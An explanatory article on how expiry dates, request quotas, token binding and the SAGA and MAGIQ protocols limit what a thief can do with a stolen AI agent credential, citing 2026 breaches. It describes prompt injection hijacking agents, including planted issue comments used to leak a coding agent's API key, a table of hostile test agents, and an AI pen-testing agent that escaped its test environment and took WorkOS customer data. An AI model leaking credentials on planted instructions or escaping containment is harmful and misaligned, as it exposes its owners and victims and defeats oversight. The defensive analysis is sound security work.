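# Limiting the damage from a stolen AI agent access token with request quotas, expiry dates and blocklists

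## What an agent access token is and how it gets stolen

An access token is a piece of data that a program attaches to its requests to show that it is allowed to make them. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software, need tokens for almost everything they do beyond producing text, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database, buying another model's output, or asking a second agent to arrange a meeting. A thief with a copy of the token can often make the same requests. An expiry date limits how long the thief can do so, a quota limits how many requests the token allows, and a blocklist lets a service refuse the thief's requests once somebody has noticed the theft. SAGA, an inter-agent communication protocol that researchers at Northeastern University published in 2025, gives every token both an expiry date and a quota.

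### Issuer, holder and receiving service

The issuer creates the token after checking that the agent has a right to it. The holder is the agent that receives the token. The receiving service, or receiving agent if the request goes to another agent, checks the token on each request and decides whether to answer. For example, to let an agent schedule meetings, a user logs in on the calendar company's own page and approves the agent. The company then issues a token that covers only the calendar, and the agent attaches it to each request it sends there. Many web services do this through OAuth, a standard that lets the user approve an agent without giving it a password.

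The company that issues a token often also runs the service that accepts it. For example, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic issue API keys, which are strings of characters that customers use to call their models. An API key is a crude access token that typically works until somebody deletes it, and anyone who has it can spend the customer's money. Many agents also hold a client secret, the password an application uses to get access tokens from an issuer. Losing a client secret is worse than losing a token because the thief can keep getting new tokens after the old ones expire.

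Developers tend to store all of these carelessly. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes cloud keys, database logins and model API keys stored in plain text on the machines where agents run, in configuration files and even in command history. It also found 24,008 different secrets on GitHub, where programmers publish code, in files that configure the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It confirmed that 2,117 were valid.

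### Bearer tokens and bound tokens

Issuers commonly sign their tokens. A digital signature is a number that the issuer computes from the token's contents with a key nobody else has, and that a receiving service can check with a matching public key. A valid signature guarantees that the issuer created the token and that nobody has changed it since, so a thief cannot set a later expiry date or raise the quota. Encryption hides the contents from anyone without the right key, and its common forms also reveal tampering. Neither signing nor encryption identifies who is presenting the token, so a thief can still present a stolen token unchanged, even an encrypted one that the thief cannot read.

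A bearer token works for whoever presents it. API keys and most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. A bound token works only with its holder's secret key.

OAuth has two standard ways of binding a token. In the newer one, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, 2023), the agent generates a private and public key pair. When it asks for a token, it sends the issuer the public key, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of that key into the token. The agent then sends a short proof, signed with the private key, with every request. The proof contains the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a single-use identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service checks the signature, compares the signing key with the fingerprint in the token, and rejects the request if the proof is stale or was meant for another address. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce the proof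 because they don't have the private key.

A thief who intercepts a token together with a fresh proof can resend both to the same address until the proof goes stale. The thief can even change the request's contents, because the proof's signature does not cover the body. A service can prevent this by recording each proof's identifier and rejecting repeats.

Mutual TLS, the older method, builds the binding into the connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The receiving service then accepts the token only if the token contains that certificate's fingerprint. Each proof works for only one connection, so an eavesdropper can't reuse it. In practice, the drawbacks are that every agent needs a certificate and that any equipment that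 ends the encrypted connection on the service's behalf has to pass the certificate details to the service.

### Copied tokens, stolen keys and hijacked agents

How much binding helps depends on what the thief has. With a *copied token*, the thief has only the token, perhaps from a log file or a database. The thief can use a copied bearer token until it expires or somebody revokes it (makes it invalid before its expiry date), but cannot use a copied bound token.

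Context.ai, which made an AI office assistant, suffered a theft of this kind in spring 2026. The company reported in a *Security Update* that an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one. According to Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, the attacker then took over the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems.

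Binding tokens to private keys might not have protected Vercel, because an intruder who can read a company's stored tokens may be able to read its private keys too. A thief with *stolen keys* can sign valid proofs, so the receiving service can't use the token to tell the thief from the holder. The thief can usually get new tokens in the holder's name as well, so access can continue after any single token expires. A stolen client secret has much the same effect. What an intruder can take therefore depends on where the holder stored the keys. Some chips and cloud services sign on request but never release the private key, so an intruder on a machine that relies on one can get signatures only while the break-in lasts.

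An attacker who controls a *hijacked agent* does not need to steal its token, because the agent itself makes the harmful requests. The usual method is prompt injection, which Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *Threat Research*, compare to social engineering. The agent reads a web page or email in which an attacker has planted instructions, and follows them. Microsoft (2026) warned that OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent program, reads untrusted text, downloads and runs outside code, and acts with whatever credentials its owner assigned to it. Binding the token to the agent's keys does not help, because the agent has those keys and signs each request correctly. A quota still counts the requests, and a blocklist can still shut the agent out, though this also stops its legitimate work.

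An attacker who hijacks an agent may also be able to copy its token. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent inside a project's automated workflows, could leak the agent's own API key. The software removed secrets from the environment of the shell commands that the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool had no such protection. It could open a system file that lists the environment variables, which are named settings where programs often keep secrets. The agent also read comments and issue reports from strangers, so an attacker could plant instructions there to leak the key. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, but it shows how brief control over an agent can give an attacker a bearer token that keeps working long afterwards.

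### The break-ins of autumn 2026

Thieves were collecting AI keys on a large scale by late 2026. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October and three more in the first days of November. Judging by the public accounts, the attackers were looking for environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. These keys are easy to turn into money because there is a market of brokers who resell model access.

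Northflank, a cloud hosting company, was the ninth. On 30 October it posted the instruction "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted" on its status page, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Northflank later added that users had reported unauthorised use of their AI API keys. Its engineers had looked at the first alert within a minute and changed the network rules within twenty, but this could not stop the attackers from using keys they already had. Northflank only stored copies of those keys. It had not issued them and did not receive the requests made with them, so each customer had to revoke the keys with each AI provider. By the times in KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), the instruction to do so came more than two hours after the alert.

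Two days later Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs and agents for developers, made a similar announcement. Its chief technology officer, Allam (2026), wrote in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had reached the environment variables of some of its customer organisations. Allam did not say what the variables contained, so it is unclear whether they included AI keys.

The break-in at WorkOS, a seller of login and access-control services, was separate from this series, though WorkOS noticed it on the same day as Northflank noticed its own and told customers on 2 November. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The agent found an internal sales tool reachable from the internet and got in with a predictable credential meant for development work. It took contact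 details, account histories and excerpts from customer conversations. WorkOS lists no access tokens among the exposed data, and the researcher confirmed having deleted all of it.

Railway, another hosting company, has published the fullest account of a theft that did involve keys. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe an attacker who partly escaped the isolation around a software build and obtained a credential belonging to Railway's build servers. Railway had meant that credential only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it, which let the attacker read the stored records of other customers' builds, some of which contained secrets. The attack continued through another entry point, and by the end the attacker had decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or roughly 100,000. The stolen AI keys led to $740,000 in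 fraudulent charges, according to eSecurity Planet (*Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges*, 2026).

Attackers can sometimes get credentials without breaking in. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who had agents search GitHub for OAuth client secrets that developers had published by mistake. The agents ran on ARTEX, the open-source framework for automated penetration testing that the researcher in the WorkOS case was using. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that, from 28 October, somebody at a single internet address used still-valid application credentials to sign in to other organisations' cloud accounts. In one case the attackers copied data from storage accounts and from Azure Key Vaults, where companies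 keep their secrets, and misused the victim's AI services.

The speed of this attack is new. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that five minutes passed between the start of one GitHub search and the first data leaving a key vault. A batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one. GitGuardian sponsored the article and has an interest in alarming its readers, but the timings come from Microsoft's investigation. In the terms used above, this was a theft of keys, because a client secret lets the thief obtain tokens at will.

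### The exposure window

The exposure window is the period from the theft of a token until every service refuses requests that carry it, so noticing the theft does not end the window. At Railway, the attacker broke out of the build at 07:28 UTC on 20 October and took the build credential. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and the company revoked the credential at 17:28. The window lasted about ten hours, including three and a half hours after the alert.

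A leaked key can keep working for months if nobody revokes it. LiteLLM, an open-source tool for AI developers, accidentally published a master key in May 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that staff spotted the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key, and an attacker used it in October. At Zeabur, a hosting platform, the administrators' tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) says Zeabur overlooked these tokens when it replaced its credentials after a breach in August. In October, an attacker with leaked internal credentials read about 3.2 million environment variable records there.

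The length of the window is a poor guide to how heavily the thief uses the token. Read and McCarthy followed one company's key after a thief took it from a breached platform. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested it with a single call to a Claude model. For the next four days the thief's side made only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently automatic checks that the key still worked. Then the attacker probed which models the key could reach, and over thirty hours sent about 800,000 calls, or about seven a second, compared with at most about 500 in the first four days. Roughly 90% of the 800,000 calls succeeded before somebody disabled the key. Similarly, in the WorkOS intrusion the agent first got in on 25 October, and the bulk copying came on 30 October, through an interface with no limit on the request rate.

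This is why the number of requests matters separately from how long a stolen key works. If the key had expired three days after the theft, the thief would have got almost nothing from it. A quota would have limited the surge in requests whenever it came, but the key's owner was also a heavy user, so a quota tight enough to restrict the thief might also have restricted the owner.

When a thief wants model output, the number of requests measures the loss almost directly, because every call costs money. It is a much worse measure when the thief is after another credential. The attacker at LiteLLM used the exposed master key to get one access token, which gave control of all the project's code repositories, and then distributed a version of the tool that stole its users' passwords and keys. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. A quota of a few hundred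 requests on the master key would probably not have prevented that, but an expiry date in June would have.

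## How SAGA issues and checks a limited token

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS network security conference, describes a protocol for AI agents that belong to different people or companies and deal with each other directly. The protocol lets each owner decide which outside agents may contact their own. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common way for such agents to exchange messages, has no way to enforce these decisions, but SAGA can carry Agent2Agent messages inside its own connections.

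Suppose Bob's agent wants to arrange a meeting with Alice, whose agent manages her calendar. Bob's agent will make the requests, so it will be the token's holder. Alice's agent is the receiving agent. In SAGA, the receiving agent creates the token, so Alice's agent is also the issuer. The two agents find each other through the Provider, a central registry that stores every agent's address, public keys and contact policy (the owner's rules on who may contact the agent).

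### Registering the agents

Alice opens an account with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to check that she is a real person. When she registers her agent, she generates three kinds of key pair for it. She gives the public half of each pair to the Provider, and the private half stays with the agent. The TLS keys identify the agent when it opens an encrypted connection. The access keys are long-term and are used to make tokens. The one-time keys come in a batch, and any agent that wants a token from Alice's agent needs one of them.

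Alice signs the public half of each one-time key. She also signs the agent's network address together with its long-term public keys. The Provider verifies the signatures, checks that no other agent has the same name or address, and adds its own signature to the record. Bob registers his agent in the same way.

### From a one-time key to a token

Bob's agent connects to the Provider and asks to contact Alice's agent. The Provider looks for a matching rule in Alice's contact policy. A rule can name one particular agent, all the calendar agents at a company, or everybody at that company, and if several rules match, the most specific one applies. The rule also sets how many one-time keys Bob's agent may receive in total, which caps its renewals. If the policy allows the contact, the Provider sends back the record of Alice's agent and a single one-time key. Syros and colleagues chose to release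 keys one at a time so that an attacker who takes over Bob's agent finds fewer keys to use, although this requires more trips to the Provider.

Bob's agent checks Alice's signatures on the record and on the one-time key. It then opens a mutual TLS connection directly to Alice's agent and sends the one-time key and its own record with the Provider's signature. Alice's agent verifies that record and checks that the one-time key is valid.

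The agents now need a secret key that nobody else has. They compute it by Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that gives two parties the same secret although each reveals only a public number. In the textbook version, everybody knows a prime number p and a base g. One party picks a secret number x and publishes the remainder of gˣ after division by p. The other does the same with a secret number y. Each then raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder. The results agree because (gʸ)ˣ = (gˣ)ʸ. With p = 23, g = 5 and the secrets 7 and 3, the public numbers are 17 and 10, and both 10⁷ and 17³ leave a remainder of 14. Anyone could find secrets this small by trial and error, but for a suitable prime with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the secrets on an ordinary computer. SAGA's software uses a version based on elliptic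 curves, which needs much shorter keys.

Alice's agent combines the private half of the one-time key with the public access key of Bob's agent. Bob's agent combines its private access key with the public half of the one-time key. Both get the same result and use a standard function to turn it into an encryption key. Every one-time key is different, so every token gets a new encryption key. A thief who intercepts the public half of the one-time key on its way to Bob's agent can't compute the encryption key, because that also requires a private key from one of the two agents.

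Alice's agent then writes the token, encrypts it under the shared key, stores a copy and sends it to Bob's agent. The token contains:

- a nonce, which is a random number that makes the token different from all others;
- the time of issue;
- the time of expiry, so that the difference between the two times is the lifetime;
- the quota, which SAGA writes as Qmax;
- the public access key of Bob's agent, which binds the token to that agent.

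Bob's agent has the same encryption key as Alice's agent, so it could forge a token with a later expiry date and a larger quota that would still decrypt correctly. Alice's agent can detect the forgery by comparing the token it receives with its stored copy of the one it issued. If Alice's agent signed its tokens, Bob's agent couldn't forge them, and this comparison wouldn't be needed to rule out forgery.

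Syros and colleagues describe the token as scoped to a specific task, and both agents discard it when the task is finished. But none of its five fields names a task or restricts what Bob's agent may ask for. As specified, the token limits how many requests Bob's agent can make and for how long, so Alice's agent has to decide by other means which requests are reasonable.

### The checks on each request

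Bob's agent attaches the token to every request. Alice's agent checks that it issued the token to the agent now presenting it, that the token has not expired, and that the requests so far have not used up the quota. If the connection drops, Bob's agent can open a new one and keep using the same token. Once the token expires or its quota runs out, Bob's agent has to get another one-time key from the Provider and repeat the whole exchange.

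The identity check works much like OAuth's mutual TLS binding. The Provider's signature on the record for Bob's agent covers both the agent's TLS certificate and its public access key. Alice's agent can therefore use the certificate on the connection to find the matching access key and compare it with the one in the token.

Once the Provider has handed over the one-time key, it takes no further part, and requests travel directly between the two agents. One reason Syros and colleagues give for this is to keep the Provider from becoming a bottleneck. It also saves time, since each request might otherwise have to wait for a server on another continent. But it means the Provider doesn't know how many requests Bob's agent has made and can't refuse the next one. If Alice blocks Bob's agent in her contact policy, the Provider stops giving it one-time keys, but this doesn't by itself cancel a token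 the agent already has.

Alice's agent therefore has to enforce both limits itself. The token contains the quota but not the number of requests left, so the agent must keep a count. It also needs a reliable clock to check the expiry date. A mistake in its software could make the limits ineffective even if every token contains the correct limits. But Alice's agent also has the most reason to enforce them well, because they protect it and the calendar behind it.

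SAGA's one-time keys and quotas do much less for Bob's agent than for Alice's, because they apply to the requests Alice's agent receives and nothing comparable restricts what it sends back. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a later design by a team that includes two of the SAGA researchers, removes this asymmetry by giving each agent a budget of messages and a budget of time. When both agents are honest, the smaller message budget and the smaller time budget apply.

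### Eight attackers

Syros and colleagues built eight hostile agents and ran them against their implementation. In the table, the target is always Alice's agent.

| Attack | What the hostile agent does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Connects without a valid TLS certificate | Alice's agent rejects the connection |
| A2 | Connects with neither a one-time key nor a token | Alice's agent ends the session |
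| A3 | Presents an expired or spent token | Alice's agent closes the connection |
| A4 | Presents another agent's signed record as its own | The signature does not match the hostile agent's details, so verification fails |
| A5 | Presents a token that Alice's agent issued to another agent | Alice's agent sees that the access keys differ and closes the connection |
| A6 | Asks for contact that Alice's policy forbids | The Provider refuses to give it a one-time key |
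| A7 | Tries to register copies of itself | The Provider refuses, because only a verified person can register agents |
| A8 | Presents a valid token under the identity that the token names | Alice's agent answers until the token expires or the quota runs out |

A5 is the theft of a copied token. Because the thief has to connect under another identity, Alice's agent refuses the first request, regardless of the token's lifetime or quota.

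In A3 the limits themselves cause the refusal, whoever is presenting the token. Bob's own agent would get the same answer.

In A8 every check succeeds. The attacker has either stolen the keys of Bob's agent or hijacked the agent itself, so binding doesn't stop the attack. The expiry date and the quota matter most in this case, because nothing else in the token restrains the attacker. Once the token reaches either limit, the attacker's next request falls under A3, and Alice's agent refuses it.

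Suppose the quota is ten, as it was when Syros and colleagues timed agents on whole tasks, and an attacker takes over Bob's agent after it has made four requests. The attacker can make at most six more requests with that token, and fewer if it expires first. Copying the hijacked agent doesn't raise this limit, because the copies share one identity and the quota belongs to the token. However, the attacker could ask the Provider for another one-time key, and could also contact other agents whose owners allow contact from Bob's agent. Each of those agents would issue a token with its own quota. SAGA therefore limits what the attacker can do to each receiving agent, but not the total across all of them. In MAGIQ, when an agent coordinates several others on a task, its owner limits the total number of messages, and the agent divides that allowance among the agents it contacts.

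The NDSS slides say that SAGA "successfully mitigated" all eight attacks. It blocked seven completely, but in A8 the attacker got some answers before being cut off. The harm depends on what the attacker sends. Six questions about Alice's free afternoons would do little harm, but a single message with planted instructions might hijack Alice's agent in turn. The slides list defence against prompt injection among SAGA's non-goals.

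The eight attacks are also a narrow test, because the first seven each run into a check that the designers had put into the protocol. The results are good evidence that the software carries out those checks, but they can't reveal an attack that nobody thought of.

### What SAGA takes for granted

SAGA's guarantees depend on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) points out that SAGA relies on the Provider to follow the protocol and protect its registries, and that a compromised Provider could, for example, hand out one-time keys against an owner's wishes. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also co-wrote the SAGA paper. The protocol calls for an external authority to issue the certificates, but the version that Syros and colleagues tested ran that authority as part of the Provider, which gave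 the Provider even more power than the protocol requires.

SAGA also assumes that attackers can't read or alter TLS traffic, forge signatures or work out a Diffie-Hellman secret from the public numbers. These are ordinary assumptions today, but a large quantum computer would defeat the public-key cryptography that SAGA uses. Avizeh and colleagues cite draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that would deprecate these methods by 2030 and retire them by 2035. An attacker with such a computer could work out the private keys of Bob's agent from its public ones and use them as a thief would use stolen keys. Short token lifetimes would not help much, because the access keys and TLS keys outlast any single token. MAGIQ replaces the vulnerable methods with others that should withstand quantum computers.

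SAGA assumes that the Provider's identity check keeps out fake users. Otherwise an attacker could open many accounts and register agents under each. If an owner's contact policy admits a broad group, every new agent in that group would get its own allowance of one-time keys, so limits on each agent would do little to restrain the attacker. The identity check also connects each agent to a person who can be held responsible for what it does.

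### What the formal proofs cover

Syros and colleagues also checked the protocol with Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs that analyse security protocols mathematically. The user writes down the messages, the keys and the property that should hold, and the program looks for any sequence of steps that lets an attacker violate it. This search is much wider than a test with eight attackers. In the SAGA models, the attacker can intercept any message and make up new ones, but can't break the cryptography.

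The slides list three proven properties: authentication of agent registration, authentication of agent communication, and secrecy of agent communication. Authentication here roughly means that a message or record comes from the party it names, and secrecy means that an attacker on the network can't learn what the agents send each other. These results support the refusals in A4 and A5, which depend on an attacker being unable to impersonate another agent.

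Neither the quota nor the expiry date is on the list. In their conference abstract, Syros, Suri and colleagues credit the token mechanism with both fine-grained control over an agent's interactions and "formal security guarantees", which could give a different impression. Avizeh and colleagues write more exactly that SAGA's ProVerif proofs cover the basic security of the messages, and that SAGA has no security model for how owners define policies and how the system enforces them. Because their team includes two of SAGA's authors, this is probably the best available reading of what the proofs establish.

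The way ProVerif works helps explain the gap. It translates a protocol into logical rules, such as "an attacker who has this message and this key can obtain that one". According to *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008), which describes the method, this translation discards the number of times each action is repeated, so ProVerif can cover an unlimited number of sessions at once. But proving that Alice's agent answers at most ten requests requires a model that counts them, so proving secrecy does not also prove that the quota holds. Expiry is similarly difficult to prove because models of this kind usually contain no clock.

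The evidence that SAGA's limits work is therefore the A3 test, in which the software refused expired and spent tokens. This is reasonable evidence for such simple checks, since Alice's agent only compares two times and two numbers. It is weaker evidence for unusual conditions, such as many simultaneous requests, which a few trials may never produce.

MAGIQ makes the sender use up one secret value with each message, because a proof about limits requires more than a number in the receiving agent's memory. The sender starts from a secret value and applies a one-way function to it n times, producing a chain of values that is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to compute backwards. The owner signs the last value together with the length n. Each message then reveals the value one step further back, and the recipient applies the function once to check that the result matches the previously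 revealed value. After n messages, the chain is used up and the sender has no budget left.

Avizeh and colleagues proved that this design enforces the message budgets as long as one of the two agents is honest. Their result for time limits is weaker because it depends on an outside clock that all parties trust, and because only the honest agent's own time limit is certain to hold if the other agent is dishonest. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls the corrupted agents before the protocol starts, so it does not directly cover an attacker who takes over an honest agent mid-session, after part of its budget has been used.

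## Limiting a token by time

A receiving service can check an expiry date with only the token, a clock and the issuer's public key. Many OAuth issuers use the JSON Web Token, a standard format for signed tokens made up of named fields. The expiry field contains the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. To create a five-minute token at noon UTC on 1 December 2026, an issuer adds 300 to the current count of 1796126400 and writes 1796126700 into the field. On every request, the service compares this number with its own clock and refuses the token once the clock reaches it.

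The service can check the expiry date without contacting the issuer, because the date is in the token and the signature guarantees that the issuer wrote it. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* describes such a check for agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol. The server downloads the issuer's public keys and keeps a copy, which it uses to check each token's signature, issuer, intended recipient, permissions and expiry date. This saves a network trip on each request and works even when the issuer is offline. Expiry also ends a thief's access when nobody has noticed the theft.

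A service that checks tokens offline doesn't find out if the issuer cancels one early. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation extremely hard or even impossible when services check tokens entirely offline (*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, 2026). IDPro's *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* suggests short-lived tokens for organisations that are not ready to revoke tokens in real time. Some issuers avoid the problem by using random strings as tokens and keeping the expiry dates in their own database, but then the service has to ask the issuer about each token.

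Expiry also doesn't stop work that has already begun, because the service checks the expiry date only when a request arrives. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives an example in which one agent sends another a task at 11:00 and is notified at 18:30 that it is finished. A thief could start a job that long with a token that expires one second later.

### Clock error

Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. If the service's clock is ahead of the issuer's, the service refuses tokens that should still be valid for a few seconds. To avoid this, many services accept tokens for a short time after they expire. The JSON Web Token standard allows this tolerance, which is usually a few minutes at most.

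The tolerance adds to how long a stolen token can be used. Suppose the issuer's clock is *a* seconds fast, the service's clock is *b* seconds slow, and the service tolerates *c* seconds. A token with lifetime L then works for L + *a* + *b* + *c* seconds after it is issued. If L is 60 seconds, each clock is wrong by two seconds and the tolerance is five minutes, the token works for 364 seconds, about six times as long as the issuer intended. Cutting the lifetime from 60 seconds to 30 would make little difference unless the service also cut its tolerance.

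SAGA avoids most of this problem because Alice's agent both issues the token and checks it. If the agent's clock is ten minutes fast, it writes an expiry date that is ten minutes too late, but the clock also reaches that date ten minutes early. The errors cancel unless the clock's error changes during the token's lifetime, for example because the machine corrects the clock.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) warn in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a Linux Foundation standard, relies on external clocks for token expiry, and that these clocks can drift when the network is unstable. An attacker who can turn a service's clock back can make an expired token work again.

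### How many requests a thief can make

Suppose a thief copies a token at time *t* and can make *v* requests per second with it. If the token expires at time *e* and the clocks are right, the thief can make at most *v* × (*e* − *t*) requests. The worst case is a theft immediately after issue, when the whole lifetime *L* remains and the limit is *v* × *L*. If the theft is equally likely at any moment of the lifetime, the average time left is *L*/2, so the average limit is *v* × *L*/2.

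That average applies to an intruder who breaks into the holder's machine at a random moment. It is too low for a thief who intercepts tokens as the issuer sends them out, and too high for one who finds them in an old log file, where most have already expired. A thief can also share copies of a bearer token among many machines, so *v* is the machines' combined rate. In practice, the service's capacity and rate limits cap *v*.

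Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calls the same product, *v* × L, the "velocity vulnerability", but counts requests from the moment the token is revoked instead of the moment it is stolen. The worst case is the same, because a service that checks only the expiry date keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. The first row below gives Parakhin's figures for a 60-second token, and the other rows apply the same formula to longer lifetimes. The average is half the worst case.

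| Lifetime | 1 request per second | 100 requests per second | 10,000 requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 360,000 | 36 million |
| 24 hours | 86,400 | 8.64 million | 864 million |

Parakhin assumes that a human makes one request per second and that software running on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that can run many short programs at once, makes 10,000. The higher figure describes computing capacity, and few services would answer requests from a single token that quickly. In the theft that Read and McCarthy followed, the thief made about 800,000 calls with a stolen model key, averaging about seven a second during the main surge. At that rate, a newly issued 60-second token would have allowed a little over 400 calls, and a five-minute token a little over 2,000.

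Issuers often chose their token lifetimes with people in mind. An impostor who clicks through a website by hand, making one request per second, can make only 60 requests before a 60-second token expires. To hold a program that makes 100 requests per second to the same total, the issuer would have to cut the lifetime to 0.6 seconds. At 10,000 requests per second, the lifetime would have to be six milliseconds. Many network trips take longer than that, and ordinary clock errors can easily be larger, so a legitimate agent could hardly use such a token.

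Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten requests per second should have tokens limited by number of uses rather than by time, and supports this with a simulation of both. The argument against relying on time alone is convincing, but dropping the expiry date would be a mistake, because an expiry date stops thieves who wait before using a key heavily, as the thief in Read and McCarthy's case did.

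### Refresh tokens and the total lifetime

An agent's access token can expire every few minutes without the user having to log in again or approve anything, because the agent can fetch a new one itself. OAuth issuers often give the agent a second credential, called a refresh token, which it sends to the issuer to get a new access token when the old one expires. Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools, gives the example of a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor, whose access token might last 15 minutes.

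The agent sends its access token to a service with every request, but it sends the refresh token only to the issuer. A leak from a service's log files therefore exposes only the access token, which soon expires. An intruder on the agent's own machine will probably find both tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the OAuth standard, warns in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025) that refresh tokens attract attackers because they represent all the access that the user granted. A thief with a working refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so a five-minute lifetime only forces the thief to request one every five minutes.

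If the agent runs on a company's server and can keep a client secret, a thief needs that secret as well as the refresh token, because the issuer must accept the token only from that agent. Programs on a user's own computer usually can't keep such a secret from an intruder, and OAuth calls them public clients. For these, the IETF requires the issuer either to bind the refresh token to the agent's key or to replace it at every use. Replacement can reveal a theft, since the thief and the agent may both try to use the same refresh token.

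The IETF guidance also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, and lets the issuer decide how long. This disables forgotten tokens, but a thief can restart the period by using the token. If the issuer allows seven days of inactivity, one exchange a week could let the thief keep access indefinitely. A maximum total lifetime prevents this because it starts when the user approves access and exchanges don't extend it.

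The original OAuth 2.0 standard has no rule about whether refresh tokens expire. It describes them only as "typically long-lasting", according to Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, an IETF working-group draft by a Google engineer. Watson gives an example in which the user approves an application for ten days and the issuer requires it to exchange its refresh token at least every seven days:

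- If the application exchanges the token on day 2, it has another seven days to make the next exchange, and eight days of the user's approval remain.
- If it makes that exchange on day 7 instead, both periods end in three days, because the draft forbids a refresh token to outlast the user's approval.
- If it keeps the first refresh token for eight days without using it, the issuer refuses the exchange.

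The draft doesn't let access tokens outlast the approval either, so a thief who takes the refresh token on the first day loses access after ten days, no matter how often they renew the access token. But when a thief can renew, L in the formula becomes the total lifetime, which here is ten days, or 864,000 seconds. At 100 requests per second, the worst case is 86.4 million requests, compared with 30,000 for a five-minute access token on its own.

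Watson's draft defines two fields in which the issuer tells the application about any time limits, but it doesn't require issuers to set a maximum, and it allows an approval with no end date. It also discusses giving an application several refresh tokens, such as a short-lived one for financial data and a long-lived one for basic information about the user. The user would have to approve more requests, but a thief who stole the short-lived token would soon lose access to the financial data.

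SAGA has no refresh tokens, and its cap on renewals limits the number of one-time keys instead of the total time.

### Lifetimes in current standards

Standards tend to recommend short token lifetimes without specifying how short. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the standard's July revision, recommends short-lived access tokens to reduce the impact of leaks but gives no lifetime in minutes. It also requires issuers to replace public clients' refresh tokens as they are used. Duende Software, which sells software for issuing tokens, says that in practice short often means minutes rather than hours. This guidance does not apply to every server that agents connect to through the protocol, because the protocol makes authorisation optional (WorkOS, 2026).

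The same revision makes it easier for agents to get refresh tokens. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, proposed instructions for requesting them, and the protocol's maintainers accepted the proposal. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, links the change to long-running tasks across several systems. Refresh tokens make short-lived access tokens practical for such tasks, but agents that follow this guidance will also hold a credential more valuable to a thief.

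Two comparisons of agent protocols criticised A2A for not limiting token lifetimes. In November 2025, Louck and colleagues wrote that A2A tokens lack enforced expiry and sometimes stay valid for hours. In February 2026, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues wrote in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that A2A sets no strict expiry for sensitive operations.

These findings are less independent than they look. Louck and colleagues tested two other protocols but assessed A2A from earlier publications, which is also how Anbiaee and colleagues compiled their list of threats. Both groups drew on *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), in which Louck and others had suggested adding short-lived tokens bound to the agent. In another passage, the November comparison describes A2A as using "short-lived" tokens. The two statements are compatible if many companies choose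 short lifetimes but the protocol doesn't require them to.

The authentication section of the current A2A specification, version 1.0, requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request, but it sets no token lifetime and leaves agents to obtain credentials outside the protocol. Google's 2025 specification also left that step outside the protocol. A company can therefore use five-minute tokens with A2A, and a server that follows NVIDIA's instructions will refuse them after they expire. But issuing tokens that last for months wouldn't break any rule in that section either. The criticism that A2A doesn't require short token lifetimes is therefore correct, but the problem is a missing requirement, not a fault in how services check tokens.

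A fixed limit of a few minutes would also be awkward for some A2A tasks. In the specification's example of a task that finishes after seven and a half hours, the first agent gives the second a token for reporting the result. If that token expired after five minutes, the second agent would need a way to renew it before reporting the result.

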